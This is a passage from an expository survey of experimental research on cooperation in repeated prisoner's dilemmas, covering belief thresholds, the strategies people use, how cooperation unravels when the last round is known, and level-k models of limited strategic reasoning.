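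The belief threshold, or how sure a player must be of the partner before grim trigger beats always defecting, does better. Two of the pooled treatments show how much it can vary when cooperation is an equilibrium in both:

- With δ at 7/8 and g and l at 1/3, a subject needs to be only 5 per cent sure of the partner. In the seventh supergame, 86 per cent cooperated in the first round.
- With δ at 3/4, g at 1 and l at 8, a subject needs to be 80 per cent sure. Very few cooperated.

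In the first round of the seventh supergame, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated where the threshold was below one half, making cooperation risk dominant, and 16 per cent did where it wasn't. But risk dominance is not enough to make cooperation common either. In a treatment with δ at 7/8, g at 1/2 and l at 3.5, the threshold was 35 per cent, and only about a third of the subjects cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is very robust to strategic uncertainty, so that even someone who seriously doubts the partner would do well to try it.

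A newer analysis, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (2024), supports this. It leaves out the single-round games and adds four more recent papers, for a total of 161 sessions and 232,298 choices. Subjects cooperated in 10.5 per cent of all rounds when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, 18.6 per cent when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6 per cent when it was risk dominant. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also found that first-round cooperation grows over a session only if δ is more than about 0.15 above the level at which cooperation becomes risk dominant. In the running example, δ would have to exceed about 0.82. At δ = 3/4, where Ann needs to be only one-third sure of Bob, they would expect first-round cooperation to stay at around 50 per cent.

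Most of the evidence suggests that people cooperate so that others will cooperate with them later, as the theory assumes, although other motives could produce the same response to incentives. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that when cooperation can be an equilibrium, people who give more money away in other experiments are no more likely to cooperate. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, subjects could choose one move to apply if the round was the last and another to apply if it wasn't. They cooperated more when choosing for a round that wasn't the last.

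### Is doubt about the partner really the reason?

The belief threshold depends on the same payoffs and δ that make cooperation more or less profitable, so it might predict cooperation for reasons other than players' doubt about whether their partner will cooperate. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) tried to vary that doubt itself in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*.

Vespa and colleagues first changed the number of players. Suppose Ann gains from cooperating only if all her partners cooperate too, and the risk is worth taking only if she thinks the probability of that is at least 1/3. With one partner, she must think he is at least 33 per cent likely to cooperate, but with three partners who decide independently, that rises to 69 per cent for each. The experimenters also changed the payoffs, so that in some comparisons the two effects on strategic uncertainty cancelled out. In those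 comparisons, groups sustained about the same amount of cooperation, as the model predicts, though it predicted their first moves less accurately.

In another treatment, subjects could write to each other freely before the supergame. With messages, 95 per cent cooperated at the start and the ongoing cooperation rate was 80 per cent, compared with an ongoing rate of less than 1 per cent without messages. The payoffs and δ were the same, so the messages must have changed people's expectations or their sense of obligation. When Vespa and colleagues lowered δ until cooperation was barely an equilibrium, messages no longer led to successful cooperation. This suggests that the promises worked mainly by removing doubt about what others would do, because a sense of obligation should have helped in that game too.

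### Which strategies do people use?

To find out whether people make best replies, experimenters need to know their strategies, which the moves in a single supergame may not reveal.

One solution is to look at many supergames at once. A subject who usually meets cooperators will probably meet a defector eventually, and the response helps to identify the subject's strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette start with a list of possible strategies and assume that each subject sticks to one of them, apart from occasional mistakes. They then find the shares of the strategies and the rate of mistakes that make the observed moves most likely. If the list omits a popular strategy, the method assigns that strategy's users to the most similar one on the list.

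The other solution is to ask subjects for their strategies directly. In one of their own experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects specify a plan for the whole supergame. The table below shows the results for one set of payoffs (g = 2.57, l = 1.86), so only δ changes from row to row. Subjects not included in the table chose other strategies.

| δ | Belief threshold | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
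|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| **0.75** | 81% | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| **0.90** | 22% | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| **0.95** | 10% | 22% | 6% | 25% |

As δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but people's strategies change little. They change much more between 0.75 and 0.9, where the belief threshold falls from 81 to 22 per cent. The last row is less reliable because only 36 subjects played that version.

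Dal Bó and Fréchette compare 17 treatments in which researchers either estimated people's strategies or asked for them. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of the strategies in 15 of the treatments, and for at least 70 per cent in 11. People seldom cooperate unconditionally. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran laboratory sessions with previously untested combinations of δ and payoffs, and also found strategies from the tit-for-tat and grim trigger families.

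Grim trigger can be subgame perfect, but tit-for-tat generally isn't. Suppose that Ann and Bob both use tit-for-tat in the running example at δ = 3/4, and Bob defects once by mistake. In the next round Ann defects in response, while Bob cooperates because she has just cooperated. Each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other. Counting from the round in which she retaliates, Ann gets 2.86. If she forgave Bob instead, they would both cooperate from then on and she would get 4. The many people who use tit-for-tat are therefore using a punishment that would deter defection if they carried it out, but that they would do better not to carry out.

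A less demanding test is whether a strategy does well against the people actually playing. In 2008 Anna Dreber and colleagues ran an experiment that matches the running example at δ = 3/4. An estimated 40 per cent of their subjects used tit-for-tat, 21 per cent grim trigger, 30 per cent constant defection and 9 per cent suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the partner. Against this mixture, tit-for-tat earns 2.24 on average, grim trigger 2.19, suspicious tit-for-tat 1.41 and constant defection 1.22.

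In a second version, Dreber and colleagues raised both g and l to 2, which doubled the belief threshold from 1/3 to 2/3. In this version, 64 per cent of participants always defected. Always defecting earns 0.66 against that population, while tit-for-tat loses 0.32.

In both versions, most subjects chose a strategy that was among the best against the other subjects' strategies, or close to it. But a substantial minority in each would have earned more by switching, and we can't tell from their moves alone whether they chose badly or expected their partners to play differently. The samples were also small, with 22 subjects in the first version and 28 in the second.

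Researchers also disagree about whether people follow fixed strategies. Yves Breitmoser has argued that experienced subjects randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that after the first four supergames, five simple strategies account for every move a subject makes in 84 per cent of supergames that last more than one round. In their larger data set, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder find that people cooperate 97 per cent of the time after joint cooperation and 5 per cent after joint defection. When only one player has cooperated, the cooperator and the defector each cooperate about a third of the time in the next round. These similar rates seem to favour Breitmoser, because under tit-for-tat the defector would return to cooperation and the cooperator would retaliate. But lone defectors include people who always defect, and they lower the group's average even if other defectors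 go back to cooperating.

### When everyone knows the last round

No Nash equilibrium leads to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, yet Andreoni and Miller's subjects cooperated for longer as they gained experience. In other experiments, cooperation broke down earlier as subjects gained experience, so it wasn't clear whether people were learning backward induction or learning to cooperate.

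Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects. Average cooperation increased with experience in games of more than eight rounds and decreased in games of fewer than eight. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, because successful partners collect the reward more often, while someone who tries to cooperate with a constant defector still loses only once. This offers an alternative to the popular explanation that people find it hard to reason back through so many rounds.

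To separate these explanations, Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment with two sets of payoffs and two lengths of game. Most subjects played 30 supergames. The belief threshold is the same as before, except that the number of rounds H takes the place of the expected number, 1/(1 − δ):

p ≥ l / (H + l − 1 − g).

| | Four rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard payoffs** (g = 2.5, l = 2.83) | Threshold 85%, about 20% cooperate | Threshold 39%, mostly 40 to 60% cooperate |
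| **Easy payoffs** (g = 1, l = 1.42) | Threshold 41%, mostly 40 to 60% cooperate | Threshold 19%, almost 90% cooperate by the end |

First-round cooperation rates were almost equal in the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round one, as were the two games' thresholds. If difficulty with backward induction kept people cooperating, there should have been more cooperation in the eight-round game. At the start of a game, then, people seem to treat a known end much as they treat a random one, by weighing what they could gain from a cooperative partner against what they could lose to a defector.

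### Why the unravelling is slow

Embrey and colleagues also explained why earlier experiments had seemed to contradict each other. With practice, people come to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperate until a round they have chosen in advance, or until somebody defects, and then defect until the end. In games of eight rounds or more, less than half of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first supergame. By the last supergame, more than three-quarters did in every treatment but one.

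Suppose a subject always intends to defect from round 5 on, but in early supergames she often defects sooner by mistake or as an experiment. As she gets better at following her plan, her first defection comes later on average, so she seems to be learning to cooperate even though her plan hasn't changed.

If both players use threshold strategies, however, each has a reason to defect earlier. The best reply to someone who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. In the easy eight-round game, when both players cooperated in the first round, cooperation ended sooner as players gained experience. The most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten supergames. People were taking the steps of backward induction, but over an hour and a half of play and in response to their partners.

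Thirty supergames were too few to show where this process ends, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each subject and simulated much longer sessions. After 1,000 supergames of the easy eight-round game, simulated cooperation could still be above 80 per cent in the first round, but it was only about 20 per cent in the fourth and 1 per cent in the last. Cooperation was still falling slowly at that point. In the other three treatments, cooperation dropped below 10 per cent much sooner.

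This difference seems to come more from the payoffs than from differences between the subjects. When Embrey and colleagues took the simulated subjects from the easy eight-round game and gave them the hard payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 supergames. With the easy payoffs, people lose so little by defecting a round or two too late that they have only a weak reason to change.

### A minority who don't give in

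In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with people instead of a simulation of this kind. They recruited subjects online to play twenty ten-round supergames a day for twenty weekdays, with payoffs equivalent to those in the running example. Ninety-four subjects completed the study, playing an average of 375 supergames each.

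During the first week, defection spread from the last round to earlier ones, as Embrey and colleagues had found. After about the seventh day, it stopped spreading. Fifty-eight of the subjects had adopted earlier and earlier thresholds for defecting. In almost every supergame, the other 36, nearly 40 per cent, cooperated through the last round unless their partner defected first. This group earned less than the others every day from the second day on.

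A minority like this can stop the unravelling because it gives everyone else a reason to wait. Suppose that 40 per cent of Ann's possible partners are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and the other 60 per cent plan to defect from round 7. If Ann defects from round 6, she earns 7 from any partner. If she waits until round 10 to defect, she earns 11 from a resilient cooperator and 5 from anyone else, which averages 7.4, so she should wait. If nobody were resilient, waiting would earn her only 5, and she should defect from round 6.

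Mao and colleagues ran simulations in which the resilient players never changed their strategy and the others learned from experience. With 40 per cent resilient players, cooperation was stable for at least 4,000 supergames. With fewer than about 10 per cent, it unravelled completely.

Embrey and colleagues found that removing their most cooperative subjects from the simulations made only a limited difference. But they observed people for a single session, which Mao and colleagues point out is too short to identify the resilient minority of cooperators. In their own experiment, many subjects looked like conditional cooperators on the first day but gave up later. One wrote in the exit survey that they began by cooperating, were "cheated over and over again in the final rounds", and ended up defecting from round 8.

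For this reason, the month-long experiment is the better evidence about what happens after a few hundred supergames. The claim that cooperation would last indefinitely is weaker, because it depends on a simulation that assumes the resilient players will never give in. The conditions also favoured cooperation. The same two groups of about fifty people returned daily, and although they played anonymously, they could work out that they would probably meet again. Some resilient cooperators said in the survey that the prospect of meeting again made cooperation rational. Others mentioned fairness or the partner's welfare, and some gave no reason.

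Still, these people resemble the tit-for-tat player in Kreps and colleagues' model. In that model, cooperation over ten rounds needs only a 1-in-32 chance of meeting such a partner to start. Subjects in Mao and colleagues' experiment had more than a 1-in-3 chance of meeting someone similar.

### Are people's expectations correct?

Both the best replies and the slow unravelling depend on what people expect, which most experimenters have had to guess from people's choices. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked their subjects directly. They used the easy payoffs from Embrey and colleagues' experiment. About half of the 302 subjects played supergames that always lasted eight rounds, and the rest played supergames with δ at 7/8, which last eight rounds on average. After four ordinary supergames, subjects also stated in every round how likely they thought their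 partner was to cooperate, and could earn money for accuracy. In both games, slightly more than 80 per cent of experienced subjects cooperated in the first round.

The figures below come from the 2022 manuscript of the study and describe experienced subjects.

| | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error over the first eight rounds** | Less than 1 point | 2 points |
| **Largest error in any round** | 9.5 points too optimistic, in round 7 | 11 points too pessimistic, in round 1 |
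| **Forecast for round 8 after seven rounds of joint cooperation** | Below 60% | Above 95% |

The most impressive result is in the last row. Subjects in both games had seen only cooperation from their partner, but those with a known end expected cooperation to break down, while those with a random end didn't. Although the two groups were behaving in exactly the same way, they understood that their games were different. If the subjects with a known end had expected their partner to repeat the previous move, their forecasts for round 7 would have been almost three times as optimistic as the ones they gave.

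When partners had cooperated up to that point, subjects still predicted only about 60 per cent of the fall in cooperation between rounds 6 and 7. Forecasts were also poor after unusual events. In games with a random end, among subjects who had cooperated in the first round while their partner defected, only 29 per cent could place the probability of the partner's next move in the correct third of the scale.

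Individual subjects varied widely around these averages. In 58 per cent of cases, a subject's forecast for the first round differed by more than 20 percentage points from the rate at which their own partners had cooperated. So subjects weren't just reporting what they had seen, and two people with the same history could make quite different forecasts.

### Do the beliefs justify the strategies?

Aoyagi and colleagues worked out from the forecasts which strategies the subjects expected to face. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will either always defect, always cooperate or play grim trigger, and before the first round she puts the chance that he will cooperate at 60 per cent. She must then believe there is a 40 per cent chance that he always defects. In the first round she defects and he cooperates, and she now puts the chance that he will cooperate again at 10 per cent. Only an unconditional cooperator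 would do so, so she must have started with a 6 per cent chance that he always cooperates (10 per cent of the 60 per cent) and a 54 per cent chance that he plays grim trigger.

The real analysis used ten strategies and allowed for errors. It grouped subjects by the strategy they seemed to be using and estimated one set of beliefs for each group. This method assumes that people in a group think alike and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the details are less certain than the forecasts.

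In the game with a known end, the largest group, about 30 per cent of subjects, cooperated for six rounds and defected from round 7. This was the best reply to their beliefs, since they expected everyone to cooperate for at least as long as they did, but about one subject in five defected earlier. The best reply to the actual population was to defect from round 6, though waiting until round 7 earned 97 per cent as much. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that for 80 per cent of subjects in this game, the best reply to their own beliefs involved more cooperation than was actually profitable. This small, widespread optimism helps explain why cooperation unravels so slowly.

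In games that ended at random, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which earned 94 per cent of what the best reply to the population would have. About 84 per cent of subjects belonged to groups whose strategies were almost exactly best replies to what they believed others would do. The main exception was the roughly 11 per cent who always cooperated. They expected most others to do the same, and if that were so, they could have earned much more by defecting. They may have cared about their partners.

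The constant defectors were a different kind of exception in each game. In the game with a known end, they made up 12 per cent of subjects. They expected most partners to cooperate until round 6 but still defected from the start, which was close to the worst possible reply. In the game with a random end, they made up 9 per cent and were estimated to be certain that everyone else would always defect too, which would make defecting the best reply. This estimate is hard to take literally, because most of their partners began by cooperating.

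People generally overestimated how many others were using the same strategy as themselves, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Those using the most common strategies did so only slightly. The effect didn't disappear with experience. In the game with a random end, beliefs hardly became more accurate over the session, perhaps because players who cooperate with each other never find out how their partner would have responded to a defection.

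### How much of this was common knowledge?

The experimenters tried to make the game common knowledge. Embrey and colleagues, for example, read the instructions aloud to the whole room. Subjects seem to have understood them fairly well. In a 2005 experiment, Dal Bó asked people how many rounds a supergame would last on average. Their guesses averaged 1.96 when the right answer was two and 3.81 when it was four. Yet people who had heard the same instructions chose very different strategies, as the theory allows when a game has several equilibria.

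The subjects' strategies can't have been common knowledge, because then each subject would have known what the partner was going to do. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players doesn't seem to describe what happened either. It requires each player to know the other's conjecture about what they will do. Aoyagi and colleagues asked subjects what they expected their partners to do, but not what they thought their partners expected of them. Still, subjects who overestimated how much others resembled them would probably have been wrong about their partners' expectations too.

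Aumann's theorem on agreeing to disagree supports the same conclusion. Before a supergame, the subjects in a session made different predictions about much the same pool of people, so they must have had different priors, lacked common knowledge of the predictions, or both. The lack of common knowledge is unsurprising, since nobody announced the predictions.

In the games with a known end, most people who cooperated until round 6 were making a good reply to partners who were likely to do the same, so their behaviour isn't evidence that they were irrational. But they can't have had common knowledge that everyone was rational and cared only about money, because then they would have defected from the start. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, subjects lacked even first-order mutual knowledge that everyone was trying to earn as much as possible, because it was false and nobody can know something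 false. If the resilient cooperators were rational but valued something besides money, their true payoffs were not the ones in the instructions, and the game itself wasn't common knowledge.

The messages in Vespa and colleagues' experiment may have brought people closer to common knowledge of their strategies. If Ann and Bob promise each other to cooperate, each knows what the other has promised and knows that the other knows. But the promises also make each of them more confident that the other will cooperate, and that confidence alone can take them past the belief threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether knowing what the other knows had any effect of its own.

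When the threshold for cooperating is low, people can cooperate without sharing the same beliefs about their partners. In Aoyagi and colleagues' game with a random end, cooperating was worthwhile for a subject who expected more than 19 per cent of partners to cooperate. A subject who expected half of them to cooperate and another who expected nearly all of them to would both have had good reason to cooperate. If the threshold had been 70 per cent, the first subject would have defected.

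## What if people reason only a few steps about each other?

Subjects in repeated games can have very different expectations about the same pool of partners. Equilibrium theory doesn't explain these differences because it assumes expectations are already correct. Level-k models offer an explanation in which people start from a simple guess about how others behave and reason a few steps from there.

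### Best replies without a circle

A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and in most versions of the model picks at random. A level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player best-replies to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players allow for all the levels below their own. A level-3 player best-replies to a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, weighted by how common each is in the population.

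A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. Ann's strategy is a best reply to Bob's and his is a best reply to hers, so we can't work out either one first. In a level-k model, we can work out what level 1 does from what level 0 does, then level 2 from level 1, and stop there. But the players can be wrong about each other. If Ann and Bob are both level 2, each thinks the other is level 1.

Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives two usual reasons for assuming that players think others reason fewer steps than they themselves do. First, the assumption avoids the fixed point. Second, a player who can take only two steps can't work out what a partner who takes five will do, so she has to treat him as simpler than he is.

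These players need only a finite amount of knowledge about each other. A level-2 Ann has to know Bob's payoffs, but not what he knows about hers. The models still assume some shared beliefs. Players at every level reason from the same level 0, and Strzalecki notes that his general version formally assumes common belief that other people's levels are lower than one's own.

### How many steps do people take?

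Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a given fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks. Suppose the fraction is 2/3. The target can't be higher than 67, so a rational player has no reason to choose a higher number. If everybody knows this, nobody has a reason to go above 44. If everybody knows that too, the limit falls to 30, and it keeps falling with each further step. With common knowledge of rationality, only 0 is left, which is also the only equilibrium.

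Level-k players start from 50, the average of random choices. Level 1 chooses two-thirds of that, or 33, and level 2 chooses 22. The table shows the first-round results.

| | Target is 1/2 of the average | Target is 2/3 of the average |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | 48 | 67 |
| **Level 1's choice** | 25 | 33 |
| **Level 2's choice** | 12.5 | 22 |
| **Average choice** | 27 | 37 |
| **Best choice, given what others did** | 13.5 | About 25 |

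Nobody chose 0. Almost half the choices were close to the level 1 or level 2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was 4/3 of the average. Rationality alone doesn't rule out any number in this version, but a level 1 player would still choose 67, and the median choice was 66. This suggests that people were replying to a guess about the others, rather than eliminating numbers that no rational player would choose.

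In later rounds, people chose numbers closer to 0. But the most common choice was still about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, so people don't seem to have been reasoning more deeply.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012) to make level-k reasoning as easy as possible. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious starting point is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. The subjects were 108 economics students who had not studied game theory.

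| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| **19** | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| **18** | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| **17** | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| **16** | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| **15** | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| **11 to 14** | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

When Arad and Rubinstein asked the students to explain their choices, most of those who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 described this kind of reasoning. Only one described a fourth step, and many of those who asked for less than 17 said they had guessed. A fourth step wouldn't have helped, because asking for 17 earns 23 shekels on average against the choices in the table, more than any other request. In Nagel's game, too, the best choice was about two steps from 50. People who stop after two or three steps may have judged correctly that others would stop there.

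In *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured beliefs about rationality without assuming a particular level 0. She used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own move and their neighbour's. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on Bob's move, Bob's on Carol's and Carol's on Dan's, and Dan has one move that is best whatever anybody else does. Then Dan's payoffs alone change, so that a different move becomes best for him. Carol has a reason to respond if she believes Dan is rational. Bob has one only if he believes that Carol is rational and that she believes Dan is. Ann's response requires one more level of belief.

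Kneeland found that 93 per cent of subjects in ring games were rational, 71 per cent also believed that others were rational, 44 per cent also believed that others believed this (a second-order belief), and 22 per cent held beliefs of at least the third order. If people reason the same way about the prisoner's dilemma, fewer than half hold the second-order belief that backward induction requires even with only three rounds.

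However, we can't be sure that people reason only a few steps about each other. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found that a person's level was fairly consistent within one family of similar games, but that in another family their level in one game was almost uncorrelated with their level in the next. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game may distort the level that experimenters measure. Even for the 11–20 game, Choo and Kaplan, in *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, found that the level-k account did not predict behaviour consistently across two variations with the same equilibrium but different level-k predictions.

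Together, these experiments are good evidence that most beginners reason only a few steps about each other in an unfamiliar game, but much weaker evidence that each person has a fixed level that we could measure in one game and use to predict her behaviour in another.

### When players take turns

The centipede game is closer to a repeated dilemma with a known end. Under backward induction, the first player stops at once, but this happened in only 37 of the 662 games in a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey.

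Level-k reasoning explains this. If Ann thinks Bob is likely to continue, she does better by continuing too. Players at higher levels stop earlier, but it takes many steps of reasoning before they stop at the first move. The same applies to Ann and Bob's dilemma. Suppose they play ten rounds and a level-0 player uses grim trigger. A level-1 player then defects only in the last round, a level-2 player defects from round 9, and a level-3 player defects from round 8, so two level-3 players would cooperate for seven rounds.

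People may also continue for other reasons, such as altruism or the small chance of an irrational partner in Kreps and colleagues' model. To separate these explanations, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games*, used many versions of the game for which the explanations make different predictions. The study's discussion paper, Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), describes 16 versions. Subjects chose a complete plan for each version and weren't told what other people chose until the end, so they couldn't learn from those choices or build a reputation.

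In most of the games, only about 10 per cent of subjects stopped at the first move. Level-k reasoning explained many of the other subjects' choices, and quantal response equilibrium explained most of the rest. This second model assumes that people make mistakes, that they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff, and that everyone correctly anticipates how often others will make mistakes. Altruism explained very little, and so did Kreps and colleagues' model.

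So some people's choices fit a model without a fixed point, while other people's fit quantal response equilibrium, which keeps the fixed point but gives up perfect best replies. Quantal response equilibrium also assumes common knowledge of how the players err, instead of common knowledge that they are perfectly rational.

Healy (2024) reached a different conclusion by asking subjects about their preferences, their expectations, and what they thought others expected. He found that selfish players continued in the early rounds because they correctly believed that altruistic partners would continue too. This doesn't require many altruists. Players who expect a partner to continue are therefore not necessarily failing to think far enough ahead, and choices alone may not distinguish a player who reasons only a few steps from one who knows her partners well.

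### Reasoning about whole strategies

In a prisoner's dilemma played one round at a time, level-k models predict that every player above level 0 defects, because defecting is always the best reply within a single round. The models therefore predict no cooperation at any δ, and researchers can't infer from players' choices how deeply they reason.

It becomes more useful if players reason about strategies for the whole supergame. Suppose that in the running example level 0 is equally likely to always defect, use grim trigger or use tit-for-tat. These are also the only strategies available. A level-1 Ann compares two totals:

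- If she uses grim trigger or tit-for-tat, she loses 1 against a constant defector and gets 1/(1 − δ) against either of the others. Her average is (2/(1 − δ) − 1)/3.
- If she always defects, she gets nothing from a constant defector and 2 from either of the others. Her average is 4/3.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.6. This is stricter than the equilibrium condition, δ ≥ 1/2, because Ann now allows for a one-in-three chance that Bob will always defect. At δ = 0.55, full cooperation is an equilibrium, but a level-1 player defects.

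Level-2 players do the same as level-1 players. Above 0.6, level-2 players expect a cooperative partner and cooperate, while below 0.6 they expect a constant defector and defect. The same is true of every higher level, so the model gives a definite answer in the cases where equilibrium theory allows both cooperation and constant defection.

In a level-k model, people can correctly predict what others will do while being wrong about how they reason. If Ann and Bob are both level 2 and δ is 3/4, each believes the other is level 1 and correctly expects cooperation. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though neither understands the other's reasoning.

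### Measuring levels in a repeated dilemma

*Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) is apparently the first study to measure this kind of reasoning in a repeated game. In its experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 supergames at δ = 3/4 with randomly chosen partners. At the start of each supergame, a subject picked one of ten strategies, which then determined her moves. The ten included constant defection, unconditional cooperation, grim trigger, tit-for-tat, more lenient versions of these last two, and random choice in every round.

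In the first and last supergames, subjects also estimated how common each strategy was among the other players, and could earn money for accuracy. These estimates are needed because it is hard to infer a player's level from their choice alone. With the least cooperative payoffs, for instance, constant defection is the best reply for both level 1 and level 2. But a level-1 player should think all ten strategies are equally common, while a level-2 player should expect others to choose strategies that do well against that even mix.

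Gill and Rosokha counted a subject as fitting a level if both her beliefs and her choice were close enough to those predicted for that level. A mistake in either could cost her up to about 11 per cent of the attainable payoff in the first supergame and about 12 per cent in the last.

| Subjects who fit | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| **Only level 1** | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| **Only level 2** | 20.1% | 32.7% |
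| **Both levels** | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| **Neither level** | 30.7% | 34.1% |

About two-thirds of subjects therefore fit at least one of the levels. Their choices also changed with the payoffs across the experiment's three versions, which offered different rewards for joint cooperation. The belief threshold for grim trigger was 81 per cent in the version with the lowest reward and 16 per cent in the version with the highest.

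To compare choices across the versions, Gill and Rosokha assigned each subject who fitted both levels to the level that matched their beliefs more closely. In the first supergame with the lowest reward, 84 per cent of level-2 subjects always defected, and 76 per cent of level-1 subjects chose a strategy that starts by defecting. With the highest reward, no level-2 subjects and only about 2 per cent of level-1 subjects chose such a strategy.

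Gill and Rosokha also tested the subjects' abstract reasoning by having them complete visual patterns. Among subjects who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to fit level 2. Experience had a larger effect. The chance of fitting level 2 was 22 points higher in the last supergame than in the first. But the reasoning score didn't predict how much subjects cooperated, which makes sense if deeper reasoning leads to cooperation under some payoffs and defection under others.

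These percentages depend on how much error the model allows. Hardly anyone fits either level if it allows almost none, and many people fit both if it allows a lot. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that maximised the share of people fitting exactly one level, which also makes the model look most informative. Reducing the tolerance to about 10 per cent lowers the share who fit only level 2, averaged over the two supergames, from 26 to 20 per cent.

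The effects of ability and experience are more robust. They remain when Gill and Rosokha use the lower tolerance, and also when they allow any amount of error and assign every subject to the closer level. In that case the effect of ability falls to 4.5 points.

A harder problem is that level-2 reasoning can look exactly like equilibrium play. One subject in the version with the lowest reward was certain that everybody else would always defect, and she always defected herself. Gill and Rosokha classify her as level 2, but she would have had the same belief and made the same choices if she had expected the equilibrium in which everyone defects. After 24 supergames, a subject might also believe this because her partners kept defecting. The increase in level-2 subjects may therefore reflect what people had seen at least as much as how many steps they reasoned.

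### How many messages are enough?

Limited reasoning can also help people cooperate when they can't attain common knowledge. Strzalecki shows this for the electronic mail game, in which fully rational players never go to the cinema, however many automatic messages arrive. In the earlier example, one message in ten gets lost and a player needs to be 2/3 sure that the other will be there.

Suppose level-0 players always go. Level-1 Ann then goes whenever there is a good film, and level-1 Bob goes if he has received a message. Level-2 Ann thinks Bob is level 1, so she goes only if she gets a reply, because without one there is only a 47 per cent chance that her message reached him. By the same reasoning, level-3 Bob needs two messages and level-4 Ann needs two replies.

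Each player therefore needs one more message for every two levels. If 17 messages arrive in total, everyone up to level 17 goes. Judging by evidence from the 11–20 game, that should be nearly everyone. But no number of messages is enough for every level, and players at extremely high levels behave almost like Rubinstein's fully rational players.

The cognitive hierarchy model removes even this limit, because its high-level players don't assume that everyone else is nearly as sophisticated as they are. Strzalecki proves that the same number of messages is enough for players of every level if they give enough weight to levels well below their own. In the cinema example, a player whose last message went unanswered will go if she thinks there is at least a 37 per cent chance that her partner's level is one that would go even if that message got lost. Lederman's example required the same probability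 that the partner was reckless.

If levels are distributed as in the cognitive hierarchy that best fits the 11–20 game, where the average level is 2.36, every Ann goes after one reply and every Bob goes after two messages, however high their levels. Strzalecki shows that the general result still holds when some players can reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their true share. These unlimited reasoners also go, because they expect most of the others to go. The result therefore depends on players' beliefs about each other's limits as well as on the limits themselves.

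According to Strzalecki, the early rounds of an experiment that Camerer reported in 2003 fit this well. At first, nobody playing a version of the game stayed home after six or more messages. After several repetitions with different partners, though, players wanted more and more messages, eventually more than the experiment allowed. Strzalecki suggests that they may have changed their minds about their partners or started to reason more deeply.

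Dulleck also makes coordination possible by limiting the players' reasoning, but he limits how finely they count messages, so they may be unable to tell some numbers apart. If Bob treats all large numbers of messages as "many", the argument can't proceed one message at a time to rule out going.

### Who decides what level 0 does?

Strzalecki's result depends on level 0 being willing to go. If level 0 picks at random with equal probabilities, as most level-k models assume, level 1 expects a partner to turn up only half the time and stays home. Every higher level then stays home too. A level 0 who goes only after a certain number of messages would also produce the result, but the model gives no basis for choosing among these assumptions.

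The choice of level 0 matters just as much for repeated cooperation. At δ = 3/4, Ann cooperates at every level above 0 if level 0 chooses evenly among constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. If unconditional cooperation is added to the list, she can expect 8 from an unconditional cooperator by always defecting, compared with 4 by cooperating. Always defecting now earns her 3 on average and grim trigger 2.75, so she defects at level 1 and at every higher level. Adding a strategy that no level above 0 would use has raised the threshold for cooperating from δ = 0.6 to δ = 0.8.

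Defenders of the models can answer that level 0 need not describe anybody. Gill and Rosokha quote a review by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, which says that level 0 is level 1 players' model of others, and that estimates of its actual frequency are usually zero or small. But this leaves open which model level 1 players have in mind.

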